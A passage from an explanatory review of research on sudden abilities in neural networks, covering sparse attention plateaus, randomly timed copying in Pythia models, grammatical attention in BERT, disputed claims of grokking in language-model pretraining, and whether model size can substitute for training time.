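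This jump isn't grokking. The network saw 256 new sequences at every step, so its training and test losses were practically the same. It also trained without weight decay, so the jump can't come from the drift to smaller weights that Truong and Truong propose as the cause of emergent abilities. The choice of metric can't explain the jump either, because the training loss fell suddenly.

Gopalani and Hu also found repetitive outputs and near-parallel representations early in the training of the Pythia and OLMo families of language models. But these are side effects of the plateau and don't show that slow learning of attention caused the plateau in those models.

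### Why sparse attention appears suddenly

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how long such a plateau lasts in a simplified model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the right output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has to learn both the function and which token to attend to. Write w for its progress on the function and a for the amount by which the last token's attention score exceeds the others'. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

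dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

Attention can't improve until w has grown, because attending to the right token is no help to a model that can't yet use it. After that, each quantity speeds up the other, much like the two layers of weights in stepwise learning. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is approximately

(T√d / 2) · ln(ε T√d)

Doubling the sequence length therefore makes the plateau slightly more than twice as long. If the relevant token appears B times, T/B replaces T, so repetition within a sequence shortens the plateau. In two-layer transformers trained with Adam, longer sequences also lengthened the plateau and repetition also shortened it, but doubling the length made the plateau only about 1.7 times as long.

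Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on a recall task. The input lists pairs such as A 7, B 2 and C 9, followed by one of the letters, and the network has to give the matching number. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times as long to appear. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is because two attention layers have to learn sparse patterns together.

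Repeated data helped here too. The ability appeared up to four times sooner when the relevant pair was repeated within a sequence, and up to twice as soon when the training data asked about two of the letters more often than the rest. Both figures come from test data without repetition. But with very heavy repetition, the networks overfitted, and their test accuracy began to rise only late in training.

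Zucchet and colleagues compare this late rise to grokking, but their explanation makes it look more like a network abandoning a shortcut. When the queried letter appears several times in a sequence, the network can succeed by choosing the most frequent number, but this shortcut fails on test data without repetition. A few training sequences also had no repetition, and they think these eventually taught the network the general method. The counterexamples in Chou and Hoang's training data may have had a similar effect.

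### Random timing in language models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same process in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each of five model sizes, they had ten training runs with different random seeds and 154 saved checkpoints per run. In one task, the model was given a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. They counted the ability as present once the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

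Models of the same size learned to copy at very different times. Some of the smaller models never learned, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned sooner on average. Zhao and colleagues had found that chance partly determines which networks have an ability at the end of training, and these results show that it also affects when a network gains one. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar patterns in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

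To find out what changes at the jump, they compared the first checkpoint with the ability to the one just before it. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads on the prompt from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the difference in performance, so the rest of the network could use the right attention patterns before the heads had learned to produce them.

But the experiment tests this only over a short interval, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The rest of the network may have become ready only shortly before the jump. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt. Copying may be several abilities rather than one, because it appeared at different times for different prompts, and the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23% on average (compared with 5% for random sets).

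They also tracked the probability of the right token, and it rose sharply too. This doesn't fully answer the metric argument, because a probability can rise sharply even when the logits change steadily. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one's logit rises at a constant rate from 5 below the other's to 5 above it. Its probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, but it goes from 12% to 88% in just the middle two fifths of that time.

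Baherwani and colleagues have stronger evidence from synthetic tasks, where they knew the right attention pattern. In one task, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. The training loss fell in jumps, one each time the network learned another output bit. When they biased attention towards the right positions, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. In another task, the right pattern was simple but the sequences were long. At the greatest length, no network made progress in 10,000 steps without a bias, but with the same kind of bias the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length.

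More attention heads also sped up learning in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so a network with more heads is more likely to find the right one. This would explain why larger models tend to gain abilities sooner, without assuming that they memorise anything first. They also distinguish these jumps from grokking, because the training loss drops at the jump, whereas in grokking it has already converged. Their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and their tasks were elementary, so more complex abilities might behave differently.

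### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a sudden ability in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This specialisation appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. BERT improved sharply only afterwards on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. The jumps were also visible with continuous metrics.

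Chen and colleagues tested whether grammatical ability depends on these patterns by adding a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs per setting. GLUE is a collection of other language tasks.

| Attention between related words | Loss on missing words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
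| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Penalising the patterns throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. This suggests that BERT needs them, although the penalty may also have done harm by making it ignore useful words. Even with the penalty, BERT scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Among ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the patterns didn't predict how well a model did.

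Chen and colleagues link these results to simplicity bias. When they suppressed the patterns, the loss began to fall steeply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. They take this as a sign of a competing strategy that uses context differently, and argue that BERT normally neglects it because grammatical attention is simpler. By "simple" they mean easy for people to interpret, and they note that the model's representations varied in fewer independent directions just before the patterns appeared. If "simple" meant "learned first", the competing strategy might be the simpler one. The benefit of brief suppression was small and did not remain significant in longer training.

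Even if this interpretation is right, BERT's sudden improvement in grammar is abrupt learning rather than delayed generalisation. It happened while the training loss was falling steeply, not after the model had fitted its training text.

Chen and colleagues found similar curves in MultiBERTs, an independently trained set of BERT models. Later work also uses their measure. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) use grammatical attention and induction heads to mark a transition early in language-model training. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), batch size affects the emergence of both. These studies support the existence of an early transition, but the suppression experiment is stronger evidence that grammar depends on the attention patterns.

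### Claims of grokking in pretraining

Language models see most of their training text only about once, so it is hard to say when they have fitted it. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten checkpoints, using 10,000 training passages and 10,000 benchmark questions in each of four fields, including mathematics and code. They counted a passage as memorised from the point where its loss stayed low. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it on the questions.

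Li and colleagues found no single delay in generalisation shared by most of the data. They then grouped passages by when the model memorised them, and questions by when it began to get them consistently right. They paired passages with similar questions. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off. They call this local grokking.

However, the way the questions are grouped guarantees the jump. If every question in a group becomes consistently correct at the same checkpoint, the group's accuracy must jump from zero to 100% at that checkpoint and stay there. Only the delay is a finding. It is a delay between learning two different tasks, predicting text and answering questions, rather than between seen and unseen examples of one task.

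A low loss also doesn't show that the model has memorised a passage. Li and colleagues note that the loss on some text may converge before the model has trained on it, and doing well on unseen text is generalisation. As further evidence, they report that different passages take more similar routes through the model's sub-networks after memorisation, and that this similarity closely tracks benchmark accuracy. But with at most ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

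Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. The fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect, and there was no separate validation set. To create a closer equivalent of the usual comparison, they trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP. For each pair of sentences, they identified the phrases that determine which sentence is grammatical, such as "this sketch" versus "this sketches", and counted the pair as seen if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

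In the models with 60 million parameters, accuracy usually reached 80% on seen pairs before it did on unseen pairs. The delay was 100 to 900 steps in five types of grammar. To check that the delay wasn't caused by the group sizes, Muckatira and colleagues divided the pairs at random 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. These random divisions rarely produced such long delays. Around the time accuracy improved, a few attention heads also began to focus more on the word that determines the correct form, which fits the findings in BERT.

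But the seen phrases may have been easier. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and the random divisions control only for the size of the groups. Models that learn frequent skills first would show the same delay without memorising any phrase. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model might have started to get the pair right before it reached the phrase. The training loss was also still falling. Muckatira and colleagues reasonably call their result an analogue of grokking, and they acknowledge that their models may have been trained on other sentences that follow the same grammatical rules.

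### Whether model size can stand in for training time

Even if most jumps during training are abrupt learning, jumps that appear as models get larger could still be related to grokking if a larger model behaves like one that has trained for longer. Many plots of emergent abilities can't be used to test this because they show performance against total computation, which is roughly model size times the number of training steps. Zucchet and colleagues therefore say it is unclear whether such abilities come from longer training, larger models or both.

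In the modular-division experiments of Song and Ye, size and time were partly interchangeable. The number of epochs needed to generalise was roughly proportional to

N^(−1.11)

where N is the number of parameters. A network twice as large needed a little less than half as many epochs, so with a fixed amount of training, generalisation appeared above a certain size. But the smallest networks did badly on their training data as well, and somewhat larger ones learned the training and test data together. Test accuracy would therefore rise with size without any network having grokked. The narrow networks of Davies and colleagues, by contrast, had fitted their training data, so the jump with width in that experiment does resemble grokking.

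Memorising can also delay an ability until networks are larger. In one case, having to memorise random answers delayed addition until networks were 1,570 times the usual size. To extend this to language models, we would need evidence that memorising text causes the delay in a particular ability.

Longer training also can't always replace size. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, however wide they were. The networks had perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on, so having only one layer was probably the obstacle.

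A larger model may also settle more firmly on the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fit both the real grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, networks with three layers typically scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If extra layers had moved every network towards the right rule, none should have scored 0%.

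Larger models do not always learn sooner. On Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic parity task, a one-layer transformer learned reliably, while networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that the emergence of induction heads does not depend on model size. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger Pythia models learn to copy sooner, unless the heads form at similar times but larger models start using them earlier.

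An experiment on language models could settle whether a particular ability comes from grokking. Researchers would write several thousand short problems of one kind, such as sums written out in words, and insert a random half of them into the pretraining text. The random split should make the two halves equally difficult, unlike the seen and unseen grammar phrases. They would train models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, using about ten seeds per size, and record the loss on both halves throughout training. They should also vary how often each problem appears, since a model that sees a problem only once may never fit it.

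Testing models just below the size at which the ability appears would settle the question. If they solve problems seen in training but not unseen ones, and begin to solve the unseen ones when training continues, the ability arises through grokking. If they fail on both and later improve on both together, it arises through abrupt learning. If they never improve however long they train, the ability depends on something that size provides and training time can't.

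The same data would show how far model size and training time are interchangeable. For each size, researchers could measure how long the model takes to fit the seen problems and how long it takes to solve the unseen ones. If a larger model were just a faster version of a smaller one, both times would shrink by the same factor, which did not happen in Song and Ye's networks.
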